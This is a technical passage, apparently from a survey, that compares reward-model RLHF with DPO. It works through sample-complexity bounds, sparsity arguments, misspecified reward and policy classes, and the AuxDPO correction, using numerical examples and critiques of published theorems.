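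$$\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\beta}{\beta'}\,(\tilde\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a language model, the corresponding operation would raise the probability ratio of each complete text to a power and then renormalize over all possible texts. Nobody can do that renormalization exactly, so DPO must refit the model.

Refitting takes computing time but no new labels, and the two-stage method also has to repeat its reinforcement learning for each temperature. A fair comparison therefore tunes $\beta$ for both methods on the same data and reports their computing time separately. Comparing a tuned two-stage method with DPO at one default temperature would mix the effect of the method with that of $\beta$.

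### If only the top-ranked response matters

The choice of metric can change the conclusion even more. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that many applications, such as generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, need a reward that ranks the best response first, not the right probability for every response. Kang measures the error by the temperature-zero regret, the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward.

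In the two-response example, this choice is wrong only if the first response fails to win a majority of the $n$ labels. By a standard Chernoff bound, this happens with probability at most $0.84^{n/2}$, or 0.00016 for 100 labels, and the expected loss is below 0.00014. The same 100 labels and the same fitted reward give a regularized gap of about 0.006 and an unregularized gap of about 0.13. More data would barely reduce the unregularized gap, while ten times as much data would cut the regularized gap by a factor of ten. The top choice already has almost no error left to reduce.

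Kang proves an exponential bound of this kind in general. If the learner fits the reward exactly to $n$ comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the expected temperature-zero regret is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$. Reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, instead of $1/\varepsilon$ for the regularized gap. The main condition is that, for every reward in the fitted class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

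This condition is very restrictive for linear rewards. Along a straight line between two parameter vectors that favour different responses to the same prompt, the rewards change continuously, so at some point two responses tie for first place and the margin is zero. If the class contains the line between any two of its members, as a ball of parameter vectors does, the condition can hold only when all the rewards agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore informative for classes such as a finite list of candidate rewards, but not for the linear classes in the other bounds.

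An exponential rate is still possible for a particular linear reward with a clear margin, as in the example, but $c$ depends on the margin. With a true preference of 51 percent instead of 70, the bound on the probability of a wrong choice is $0.9996^{n/2}$, which is still 0.98 at 100 labels. If the margin can be as small as $1/\sqrt n$, the worst-case loss is again of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the exponential rate doesn't contradict the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for greedy policies.

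Kang's simulation has the same limitation. It used a linear reward with 25 parameters and six possible responses, and Kang searched 47 randomly generated problems to find one where the best response always led by at least 0.2. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average regret better than a curve proportional to $1/n$, with an $R^2$ of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class contained the zero reward, under which all responses tie, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

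This metric doesn't separate the methods either. Kang treats exact DPO as a reparameterization of reward-based RLHF, and in a second simulation, where the learner collected new comparisons as it went, the two methods' curves were visually indistinguishable. For this metric, DPO's top choice must be the response with the highest implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, not the one with the highest probability under the policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy picked the first response only 10 percent of the time. The fitted reward ranked that response first, but both methods' policies gave it a probability of only 0.377. If an experiment selected responses by reward score for the two-stage system and by highest probability for DPO, it would find a large difference caused entirely by the selection rule.

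## Does it matter whether the reward or the policy has more parameters?

It matters if the reward has fewer parameters than the policy. When the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, the method that estimates fewer parameters from the labels has the smaller error. In the cases theorists have studied, that method is reward-model RLHF. In log-linear models, however, DPO gets the same benefit if it is restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the smaller class. This restriction is much harder to impose on language models because they choose one token at a time.

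### Fewer parameters from the same labels

The labels depend only on reward differences, and each method makes its own assumption about which differences are possible. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the two-stage method assumed that the reward changed by the same amount from A to B as from B to C, while DPO estimated the two changes separately.

The large-sample formula from the previous section shows how much error the extra parameter adds. Suppose the true preference probability is 65 percent in both comparisons, the reference policy is uniform, $\beta=0.5$, and annotators split $n$ labels evenly between the two pairs. The expected regularized gap is then about $1.5/n$ for the two-stage method and $2.2/n$ for DPO, so DPO needs about one and a half times as many labels to reach the same gap.

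It is less clear how often real reward models are simpler than policies. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Swamy and colleagues, however, note that reward models in common use are at least as complex as the policy. The InstructGPT figures are total parameter counts, whereas $d_R$ and $d_P$ include only the coefficients fitted on fixed features.

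### A hundred reward features and a thousand policy features

Take $d_R=100$, $d_P=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, with all constants and coverage numbers set to 1. The bounds of Nika and colleagues are then $\sqrt{100/n}$ for the two-stage method and $10{,}000/n$ for DPO. They cross at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, where both equal 0.01. In general they cross at

$$n=\frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 d_R},$$

so a simpler reward moves the crossing further out. On this reading, the two-stage method is ahead up to a million comparisons and DPO is ahead afterwards.

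But the crossing comes from the loose step in the two-stage proof. With well-spread data, each method's error follows the square-root bound in small samples and later falls like its own dimension divided by $\beta n$. Taking the smaller bound for each method at each sample size gives a different picture:

| Comparisons $n$ | Two-stage, $d_R=100$ | DPO, $d_P=1{,}000$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
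| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 10 |

The two-stage method now has the smaller bound in every row, and the curves never cross. The ratio of DPO's bound to the two-stage bound is $\sqrt{d_P/d_R}$ for small samples and $d_P/d_R$ for large ones. DPO doesn't automatically benefit when the truth lies in the smaller family, because its unrestricted fit still picks up noise in all 1,000 directions.

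### Can DPO use the smaller dimension?

In the log-linear case, DPO can be restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the reward class. Under the earlier span condition, $\phi=M\psi$, the optimal policy for the reward $\omega$ has parameter $\theta_{\text{ref}}+M^\top\omega/\beta$. If DPO can choose only parameters of this form, the expression inside its logistic function becomes $\omega^\top[\phi(x,y^w)-\phi(x,y^l)]$, and its loss is again the reward-model loss. DPO therefore returns the two-stage policy and estimates $d_R$ parameters. In the example with A, B and C, the restriction forces equal steps, so DPO also fits the pooled share of 65 percent and picks C with probability 0.73.

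The reward model's advantage would also disappear if it had a separate parameter for every response, because it would then have as much noise as unrestricted DPO. The gap in the table therefore comes from the parameterization, not from the choice between RLHF and DPO.

For a language model, the restricted policy is easy to fit but hard to generate text from, because each next-token probability involves a sum over all possible continuations. The second stage of RLHF approximates this policy. Restricted DPO would reduce the number of labels needed, but engineers would still have to run something like that second stage.

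Swamy and colleagues make a similar point using the distinction between "proper" learners, which return a member of the class they assume contains the truth, and "improper" learners, which may return something outside it. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning is useful because it conveniently restricts the search to policies that are optimal for relatively simple rewards. They expect this to help even when the reward model and the policy use the same function class, because a simple reward may be easier to learn than a complicated policy. Dimension counts can't explain a benefit in that case, because an unpenalized linear fit to $d$ features has noise in all $d$ directions however simple the truth is. The learner also needs a penalty or a training procedure that favours simple functions.

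### Rewards collected over several steps

Nika and colleagues expect the difference between the reward and policy dimensions to be larger in a Markov decision process (MDP), where an agent in state $x$ chooses an action $y$, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. Annotators compare two trajectories from the same starting state, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to each trajectory's total reward $\sum_t\alpha^t r^*(x_t,y_t)$, where the discount factor $\alpha<1$ gives later rewards less weight. Transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, where choosing a token always appends it.

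The analysis models the agent's behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state–action pair:

$$\nu^\pi(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{t\ge0}\alpha^t\,P(x_t=x,\,y_t=y).$$

Nika and colleagues assume that this measure is log-linear in $d_M$ features and put the KL penalty on occupancy measures instead of policies. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, subject to the rule that the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves, gives

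$$\beta\log\frac{\nu^*(x,y)}{\nu_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}=r^*(x,y)+\alpha W(x')-W(x)-\beta,$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $W$ is a multiplier that plays the role of a value function. In the discounted sum over a trajectory, every $W$ cancels except the one for the starting state. Since the two trajectories start in the same state, that one cancels in the comparison, and a DPO loss follows.

In this setting, Theorem 7.1 bounds the two-stage method's regularized gap by a term of order $\Lambda'_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$. Theorem 7.2 bounds DPO's by a term of order $\Lambda'_M(d_M+1)/(\beta n)$, plus a term for the regularization $\lambda$. The coverage numbers $\Lambda'_R$ and $\Lambda'_M$ now use discounted sums of features along each trajectory. The proofs follow the single-step ones, so the difference in the power of $n$ again comes from the looser argument used for the two-stage method.

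A simple reward can require a complex policy. In a maze, for example, the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, so one feature describes it. But a good policy must choose the right turn at every junction, and the right turn depends on where each path eventually leads.

However, Nika and colleagues say only that $d_M$ will typically exceed $d_R$, and they don't prove that it must. Their Lemma 7.3 shows that the log-ratio for any one optimal policy is a combination of just $d_R$ functions, each consisting of a reward feature and the change in its expected future total. But these functions depend on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance, so a fixed set of features may have to accommodate many possible policies. Also, $W$ is the plain expected reward in the lemma, but in the equation above it must subtract future penalties as well. Subtracting them makes the target depend on the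 reference policy in a more complicated way than the lemma suggests.

The construction is also very restrictive because each state adds an equation that the occupancy measure must satisfy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even two-token texts have 50,001 states in which the model chooses a token, and a log-linear family with a few thousand parameters may contain no valid occupancy measure except the reference. DPO must search only valid occupancy measures, which need not form a convex set, so the problem is no longer ordinary logistic regression. The loss also contains the reference policy's occupancy measure. Nika and colleagues concede that this is hard to compute and suggest tuning the resulting term as a hyperparameter, but the term has a different value for every pair of trajectories.

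Long trajectories cause another problem, but an error in the appendix obscures it. The factor $S_R$ for lopsided comparisons should contain $F/(1-\alpha)$, because rewards add up along the trajectory, but the appendix has $F(1-\alpha)$. With $F=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the printed formula makes $1/S_R$ about 4. Total rewards can differ by 10 in this case, so $1/S_R$ should be about 22,000.

### What a token-by-token policy has to learn

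Shi and colleagues make the argument about simple rewards and complex policies directly for language models. Let $p$ be the text so far and $s$ the next token. The optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(s\mid p)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid p)\,e^{q^*(p,s)/\beta}.$$

If $s$ ends the text, $q^*(p,s)$ is the reward of the finished text. Otherwise it is a "soft" average over the reference policy's next token $s'$:

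$$q^*(p,s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid ps)}\,e^{q^*(ps,s')/\beta}.$$

The reward model only has to fit the reward of finished texts, while the policy has to represent $q^*$ at every token, and $q^*$ depends on both the reward and the reference policy.

Suppose a text has two tokens and has a reward of 1 if the second is "good" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy starts with "a" or "b" equally often. It continues with "good" half the time after "a" and 5 percent of the time after "b". At $\beta=0.5$, $q^*$ is 0.72 for "a" and 0.14 for "b", so the optimal policy starts with "a" 76 percent of the time. The first token has no effect on the reward, but the policy must still learn to favor "a". With 50,000 possible first tokens, the policy may need 50,000 different values of $q^*$.

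Once the reward is known, these values follow from it and the reference policy, so finding them requires no labels. The second stage of RLHF approximates them by sampling texts, which takes computing time. Ordinary DPO doesn't sample, so it has to get them from the labelled comparisons.

Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the policy always has a more complex target than the reward model is too strong. A result in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) illustrates this for tasks such as mathematics problems, where a response is either correct or incorrect. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a fixed margin even if the policy is only a constant factor more likely than the reference policy to answer correctly. For example, with a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, multiplying the odds of correct responses by $e^{10}$, about 22,000,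 is enough. If the reference policy is correct once in $10^{12}$ attempts, the new policy is still correct only about twice in $10^8$.

In such a case $q^*$ is almost zero for early tokens, because hardly any continuation earns the reward, and it matters only near the end of the text. Likewise, a one-billion-parameter implicit reward model trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network exactly once) learned to verify solutions without learning to generate them. The extra burden on the policy therefore depends on the reference policy and the temperature, and can be small.

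### The dual-token task

To turn the argument into a theorem, Shi and colleagues give the reward model and the policy equally many parameters but make the true reward sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. The model outputs two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\big[\psi(a)\cdot r_{\text{sparse}}+\psi_1(a,b)\big],$$

where $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the pair. The vector $r_{\text{sparse}}$ has $d$ entries, of which only $k$ are nonzero. The pair has the same features as its second token, $\psi(b)$, except for a shift of $r_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a)$ in the first one, where $r_{\text{dense}}$ may have no zero entries. The reference policy chooses the second token independently of the first.

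A token-by-token policy normalizes its second-token probabilities separately for each first token $a$. Any term that depends only on $a$, including $r_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a)$, therefore cancels from the second choice and must be included in the first-token choice instead. The policy's correct first-token parameter is $r_{\text{sparse}}+r_{\text{dense}}$, while the reward model's is $r_{\text{sparse}}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, the reward model has 10 nonzero coefficients to estimate, while DPO may have 10,000.

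Theorem 10 bounds the average squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. The upper bound for the reward model is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and the lower bound for DPO is of order $d/n$. The reward model uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the loss and sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that the minimax rate for a $k$-sparse reward is $k\log(d/k)/n$, compared with $d/n$ without sparsity. One estimator that achieves this rate has to try every set of $k$ features, which is impractical. The $\ell_1$ penalty is practical but has the slower rate $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ in general. Its rate improves to $k\log d/n$ under a "restricted eigenvalue" condition, which roughly requires the comparisons to distinguish small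 groups of features well.

For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, with constants set to 1, the rates are:

| Comparisons $n$ | Sparse reward, slow rate | Sparse reward, fast rate | DPO lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.0092 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.00092 | 0.10 |
| 1,100,000 | 0.0092 | 0.00008 | 0.0091 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.000009 | 0.0010 |

The separation in Theorem 10 holds only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, or 1.1 million comparisons here. Beyond that point, the upper bound for the reward model is higher than the lower bound for DPO, so either method could be ahead. If the fast rate applies, the reward model's bound stays about 109 times smaller than DPO's at every sample size.

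Theorem 11 translates these errors into regularized gaps. With coverage left out, it gives an upper bound of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ for the two-stage method and a lower bound of order $d/n$ for DPO. These bounds cross much earlier, at about 48,000 comparisons, where both are 0.21. The fourth root also comes from bounding the gap linearly in the reward error. Since the regularized gap is quadratic in small reward errors, well-spread data would give a two-stage gap of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ at a fixed temperature, and the bounds would again cross at 1.1 million comparisons.

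The constants are a more serious problem. Both papers treat the maximum feature length $L$ as fixed while the dimension $d$ grows, but the formal version of Theorem 10 assumes that $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$ is of order $d$. Since this trace is at least $d^2/(4L^2)$, $L$ must grow like $\sqrt d$. The restricted eigenvalue condition implies the same growth, and at $d=10{,}000$ it requires some feature differences to be at least 70 units long. The constants in the bounds grow exponentially with the largest possible reward difference, so read literally, the bounds are useless in high dimensions. A proof based on typical reward differences, which can stay moderate, might fix this. In simulations with 100 features, Yao and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ penalty did reduce the error, especially when data were scarce and the reward was very sparse.

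### Does the separation survive a fair comparison?

Theorem 10 compares a reward model that exploits sparsity with a DPO model that doesn't. Without a penalty, the reward model in this task would also have an error of order $d/n$. DPO gives the same fit and the same final policy as the sparse reward model if it penalizes $\|\theta_0-r_{\text{dense}}\|_1$ instead of $\|\theta_0\|_1$, where $\theta_0$ is DPO's first-token parameter. This is because the two likelihoods differ on the compared pairs only by the shift $r_{\text{dense}}$, which one can calculate from the features and the reference policy.

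| Estimator | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $d/n$ | $d/n$ |
| $\ell_1$ penalty centred on zero | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | No benefit from sparsity |
| $\ell_1$ penalty centred on $r_{\text{dense}}$ | Not needed | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |

The formal theorem states DPO's lower bound for "any estimator", which can't hold because the shifted penalty defines an estimator whose error is below that bound. In their Lemma 4, Shi and colleagues prove the upper bound needed to show this, and they apply it to the reward model. Their lower bound allows $r_{\text{dense}}$ to vary as if it were unknown, while their upper bound assumes it is known.

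The theorem also fixes the second-token parameter at its true value for both methods. Shi and colleagues justify this by saying that the parameter is relatively easy to estimate. In their dataset, however, annotators compare only texts that repeat one token, such as $aa$ against $cc$. These comparisons alone can't separate the two parameters, because a reward for the first token has the same effect on them as a reward for the second.

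Replacing $r_{\text{sparse}}$ with $r_{\text{sparse}}-r_{\text{dense}}$ in the true reward reverses the example. The reward model's first-token parameter is now dense, while the policy's is $r_{\text{sparse}}$, so an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty helps DPO but not the reward model. Which method benefits depends on whether sparsity is more common in rewards or in optimal policies, which the theorem doesn't establish.

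There is some evidence on whether rewards are sparse. Yao and colleagues used human preference data to train a scoring layer on 2,048 frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Adding an $\ell_1$ penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 percent over a baseline with no penalty, and kept about 4.5 percent of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent with 3,200. The gain doesn't establish that the true reward is sparse, because it could come from shrinking the coefficients in general. The number of selected features also grew with the sample, as one would expect if many features each matter a little.

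Even if these numbers are taken at face value, the advantage is much smaller than in the example with $k=10$. Keeping 7.5 percent of 2,048 features means $k\approx154$. The slow-rate separation would end at about 3,600 comparisons, and under the fast rate the reward model's error would be smaller by a factor of only 1.7, again with constants set to 1.

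## What happens when the reward or policy class is wrong?

With unlimited labels, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is wrong, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward class is wrong. If both are wrong, either method can do better. The outcome also depends on which pairs annotators compared, because a class that can't fit every preference must fit some of them worse to fit others better.

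### A reward that is not linear

Nika and colleagues assume that some linear reward lies within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their Theorem 6.1 then bounds the two-stage method's regularized gap by

$$\tilde O\big(\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}\big)+2\epsilon_{\text{app}},$$

and Theorem 6.2 bounds DPO's by

$$O\Big(\frac{\Lambda_P d_P}{\beta n}\Big)+\min\Big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\;O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big)\Big\}.$$

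Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy. The constant is $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ because replacing the true reward with the linear one changes any policy's value by at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, and the gap compares two policies. More labels don't reduce this term. DPO's bound has a second option that contains $\beta$, so Nika and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the extra term vanish as $n$ grows if the KL divergence stays bounded. They conclude that DPO benefits from bypassing the reward model.

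They also assume that the optimal policy is still log-linear, even though the reward is not linear in the reward model's features. If the reference policy is log-linear too, the closed form implies that the true reward equals $\beta(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\psi(x,y)$ plus a function of the prompt. Apart from that function, the reward must therefore be linear in the policy's features. This is plausible if the reward model is a much smaller network than the policy. If the two share features, it is impossible, and both methods return the same policy, so DPO can't avoid an error that the two-stage method has.

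If the assumption holds, $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and $\pi^*$ are the same policy, so the KL term is zero at every temperature. The proof in the appendix drops the assumption and allows for an optimal policy that may not be log-linear, in which case the KL divergence need not stay bounded. By the earlier identity, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$ is the regularized gap of the best log-linear policy, and lowering $\beta$ can increase this gap.

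A small policy class shows this, and it will serve for most of the examples below. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta(A)\propto e^{\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)\propto 1.$$

Suppose C has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. No policy in the class picks C more than a third of the time, since raising $\theta$ favours A and lowering it favours B. The best policy in the class is therefore the reference.

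| $\beta$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 0.66 |

The term that was supposed to vanish instead approaches two thirds. The bound also has a hidden factor of $Ye^{2B}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible responses. With two responses and $B=10$, this factor is almost a billion.

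Both proofs also reuse the estimation bounds for a correct model without justification. This treats the fitted reward as converging to the linear reward with the smallest maximum error, and DPO's policy as converging to the best log-linear policy. Maximum likelihood instead converges to the model that best fits the labels, which may be a different one. Suppose three responses have a single reward feature equal to 0, 0.01 and 1, and true rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0. A nearly flat linear reward fits all three to within 0.01, so $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is about 0.02. But if annotators compare only the first two responses, the fitted coefficient tends to 1, and the third response gets a predicted reward of 1. At $\beta=0.5$ with a uniform reference, the two-stage policy then picks the third response 79 percent of the time, and its regularized gap is 0.22 even with unlimited labels. Theorem 6.1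 as printed would limit this gap to about 0.02. Poor coverage can therefore magnify a small misfit, and a correct bound would have to multiply $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ by some measure of coverage.

### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues remove sampling error by giving both methods unlimited labels on pairs drawn from the reference policy. They assume exact optimization and compare the regularized values the methods achieve.

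| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the optimal policy | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Contains the true reward | Too small | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| Too small | Contains the optimal policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Too small | Too small | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

The second and third rows follow from the definitions. If the reward class contains the true reward, RLHF's first stage recovers it, and the second stage finds the best policy in the policy class. DPO chooses from the same class, so it can't do better. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, that policy also explains the labels perfectly, so DPO finds it and no method can do better.

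These results assume that the second stage finds the best policy in a restricted class, with performance averaged over the right prompts (see the section on prompts without preference labels).

**A policy class that is too small.** For Proposition 3, Shi and colleagues construct an example in which DPO does strictly worse. A and B have the same reward, C has a lower one, and C's features lie halfway between those of A and B. The policy class is the one-parameter class above. Here we set the rewards to 1, 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$.

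In the labels, A and B each beat C 73 percent of the time and tie with each other. DPO's implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$ for A, $-\beta\theta$ for B and 0 for C, so any increase for A is an equal decrease for B. The worse fits on the other pairs outweigh the better fit on A against C, so the loss is lowest at $\theta=0$. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, whose value is 0.667, whatever the temperature or the size of the reward.

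The two-stage method learns the correct reward and then searches for a policy with high value, which doesn't have to rank B correctly. It can set $\theta$ to about 10, which makes the policy pick A nearly every time. This is the best log-linear policy, with a value of 0.890, compared with 0.959 for the best policy of any kind. The gap is 0.07, while DPO has a gap of 0.29 because it converges to a different policy.

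Expanding the objective around $\theta=0$ shows that moving away from the reference improves the objective only if the penalty $\beta$ is below one third of the reward difference. For larger $\beta$, the reference is the best policy in the class, and the two methods perform equally well.

**A reward class that is too small.** The example for Proposition 5 uses the same three responses but restricts the reward model instead of the policy. Rewards must be linear in the same features as before, while the policy can be any distribution over the responses. The conflict that limited DPO earlier now limits the reward model, which assigns all three responses the same reward. The second stage therefore returns the reference policy, and the value is again 0.667. DPO can fit all the preferences, and it finds the optimal policy, with a value of 0.959.

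**Both classes too small.** When the classes match, the two methods still return the same policy, as shown earlier. Propositions 8 and 9 cover cases where one class contains the other, and each gives one example where RLHF does better and one where DPO does better. All four examples use rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the values below are for $\beta=0.1$.

- *The policy class is richer, and DPO wins.* The reward class is linear as before, and the policy class contains every policy except the optimal one. The two-stage method gets 0.667. DPO can come as close to 0.959 as it likes, although strictly speaking it has no best fit, because someone removed it from the class.
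- *The policy class is richer, and two-stage RLHF wins.* The reward class contains a single function, with rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This is wrong about B, but it breaks the tie and moves the policy towards A, for a value of 0.729. DPO remains at 0.667.
- *The reward class is richer, and two-stage RLHF wins.* Besides DPO's implicit rewards, the reward class contains the function 2, 2, 0. This exaggerates the differences but fits the labels better than a constant reward. The resulting policy picks A almost always and has a value of 0.890, against 0.667 for DPO.
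- *The reward class is richer, and DPO wins.* The reward class again includes 2, 2, 0, but the policy class allows only $\theta\ge10$. The exaggerated reward leads the two-stage method to $\theta\approx20$, while DPO stops at 10, which is better.

In the last example, DPO's advantage is only 0.0000045, because both policies pick A more than 99.99 percent of the time. The examples prove that no general ordering exists, but they were built for that purpose and don't show which outcome is common. When a single wrong reward happens to break a tie, that is luck rather than a strength of reward modelling. Experiments that restrict one network or the other are better evidence of what happens in typical cases (see the section on controlled experiments).

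### The result depends on which pairs people compared

Proposition 3 relied on an exact tie between A and B, which held DPO at the reference policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can also end up worse than the reference. They describe DPO geometrically. Think of a reward as a point, with one coordinate for each response to each prompt. The implicit rewards of a policy class with $d$ parameters form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in this much larger space. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the point on the surface that minimizes

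$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compared $y$ with $y'$, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, and the counts determine where it lands.

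Their example uses the one-parameter class above, with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The labels imply that A should be 1 above C, B should be 2 above C, and B should be 1 above A. With a single parameter, DPO can't satisfy all three. The paper's general theory assumes a large $\beta$, but in this class the implicit rewards are exactly linear in $\theta$, so the fit is easy to compute at any temperature. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives:

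| Comparisons used by DPO | Probability of B, the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only B with C | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Only A with B | 0.67 | 2.42 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | 0.62 | 2.36 |
| 90% A with C, 5% each of the others | 0.06 | 1.85 |
| *Reference policy, for comparison* | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| *Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward* | 0.98 | 2.95 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ to put A above C, which also makes B less likely. The policy then favours A, the second-best response, and has lower expected reward than the reference policy. If the remaining comparisons are split equally, this happens at any temperature once comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65 percent of the data. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward never has lower expected reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is always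 among the options and has no KL penalty.

This failure requires an unusual dataset in which some of the three pairs appear more often than others, for example because a filter kept only certain pairs. Gopalan and colleagues draw both responses from the reference policy, which is uniform here, so the three pairs would appear equally often and DPO would move in the right direction. The pair counts also affect RLHF whenever the reward class is too small, because its first stage is also a projection. The comparison in the table favours the two-stage method because it assumes a correct reward model.

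### AuxDPO, a proposed correction

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues first work out which features of the reward affect the two-stage policy. For a large $\beta$ the policy stays close to the reference, and the objective is nearly quadratic in $\theta$. Its maximum is at

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac1\beta\,I_{\text{ref}}^{\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

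where $I_{\text{ref}}$ is the Fisher information of the reference policy. For a log-linear policy this amounts to an ordinary linear regression of the reward on the policy's features, with responses weighted by the reference policy. Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the features has no effect on the answer.

AuxDPO gives DPO a place to put that irrelevant part. It adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response and fits $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to

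$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

In the example, the constraint requires $\delta$ to be the same for A and B. The model can now fit all three comparisons exactly, and the only solution has $\beta\theta=-0.5$, the same value the regression gives. The counts no longer affect the solution, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. If annotators compared only A with C, many combinations of $\theta$ and $\delta$ would fit equally well.

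Proposition 9 of the paper (not Shi and colleagues' Proposition 9) states that, with unlimited data, AuxDPO finds the two-stage policy up to an error that becomes small as $\beta$ grows. At ordinary temperatures the approximation can be poor. With $\beta=0.5$, AuxDPO picks B 67 percent of the time in the example, while the exact two-stage optimum picks it 98 percent. AuxDPO's result is only slightly better than that of DPO with equal counts.

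A bigger difficulty with real data is that the practical version has two auxiliary variables for each comparison but one constraint for each trainable parameter. Gopalan and colleagues note that language models typically have far more parameters than comparisons. The constraints then generally have only one exact solution, $\delta=0$, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, they replace the constraint with a penalty computed within each batch and keep $\delta$ away from zero to "avoid the trivial solution". The theorem therefore doesn't cover the heuristic they test on language models.

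Experiments compared the heuristic, AuxDPO, with DPO on three open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were tested on two benchmarks, RewardBench v2 and MMLU-Pro, after training either on part of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved accuracy, meaning how often a model scored a preferred answer above a rejected one, more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2, accuracy rose by 32 percent over the original model with AuxDPO and by 14 percent with DPO. When the same model generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy went from 25.4 percent before training to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, beat AuxDPO in one of the 12 combinations.

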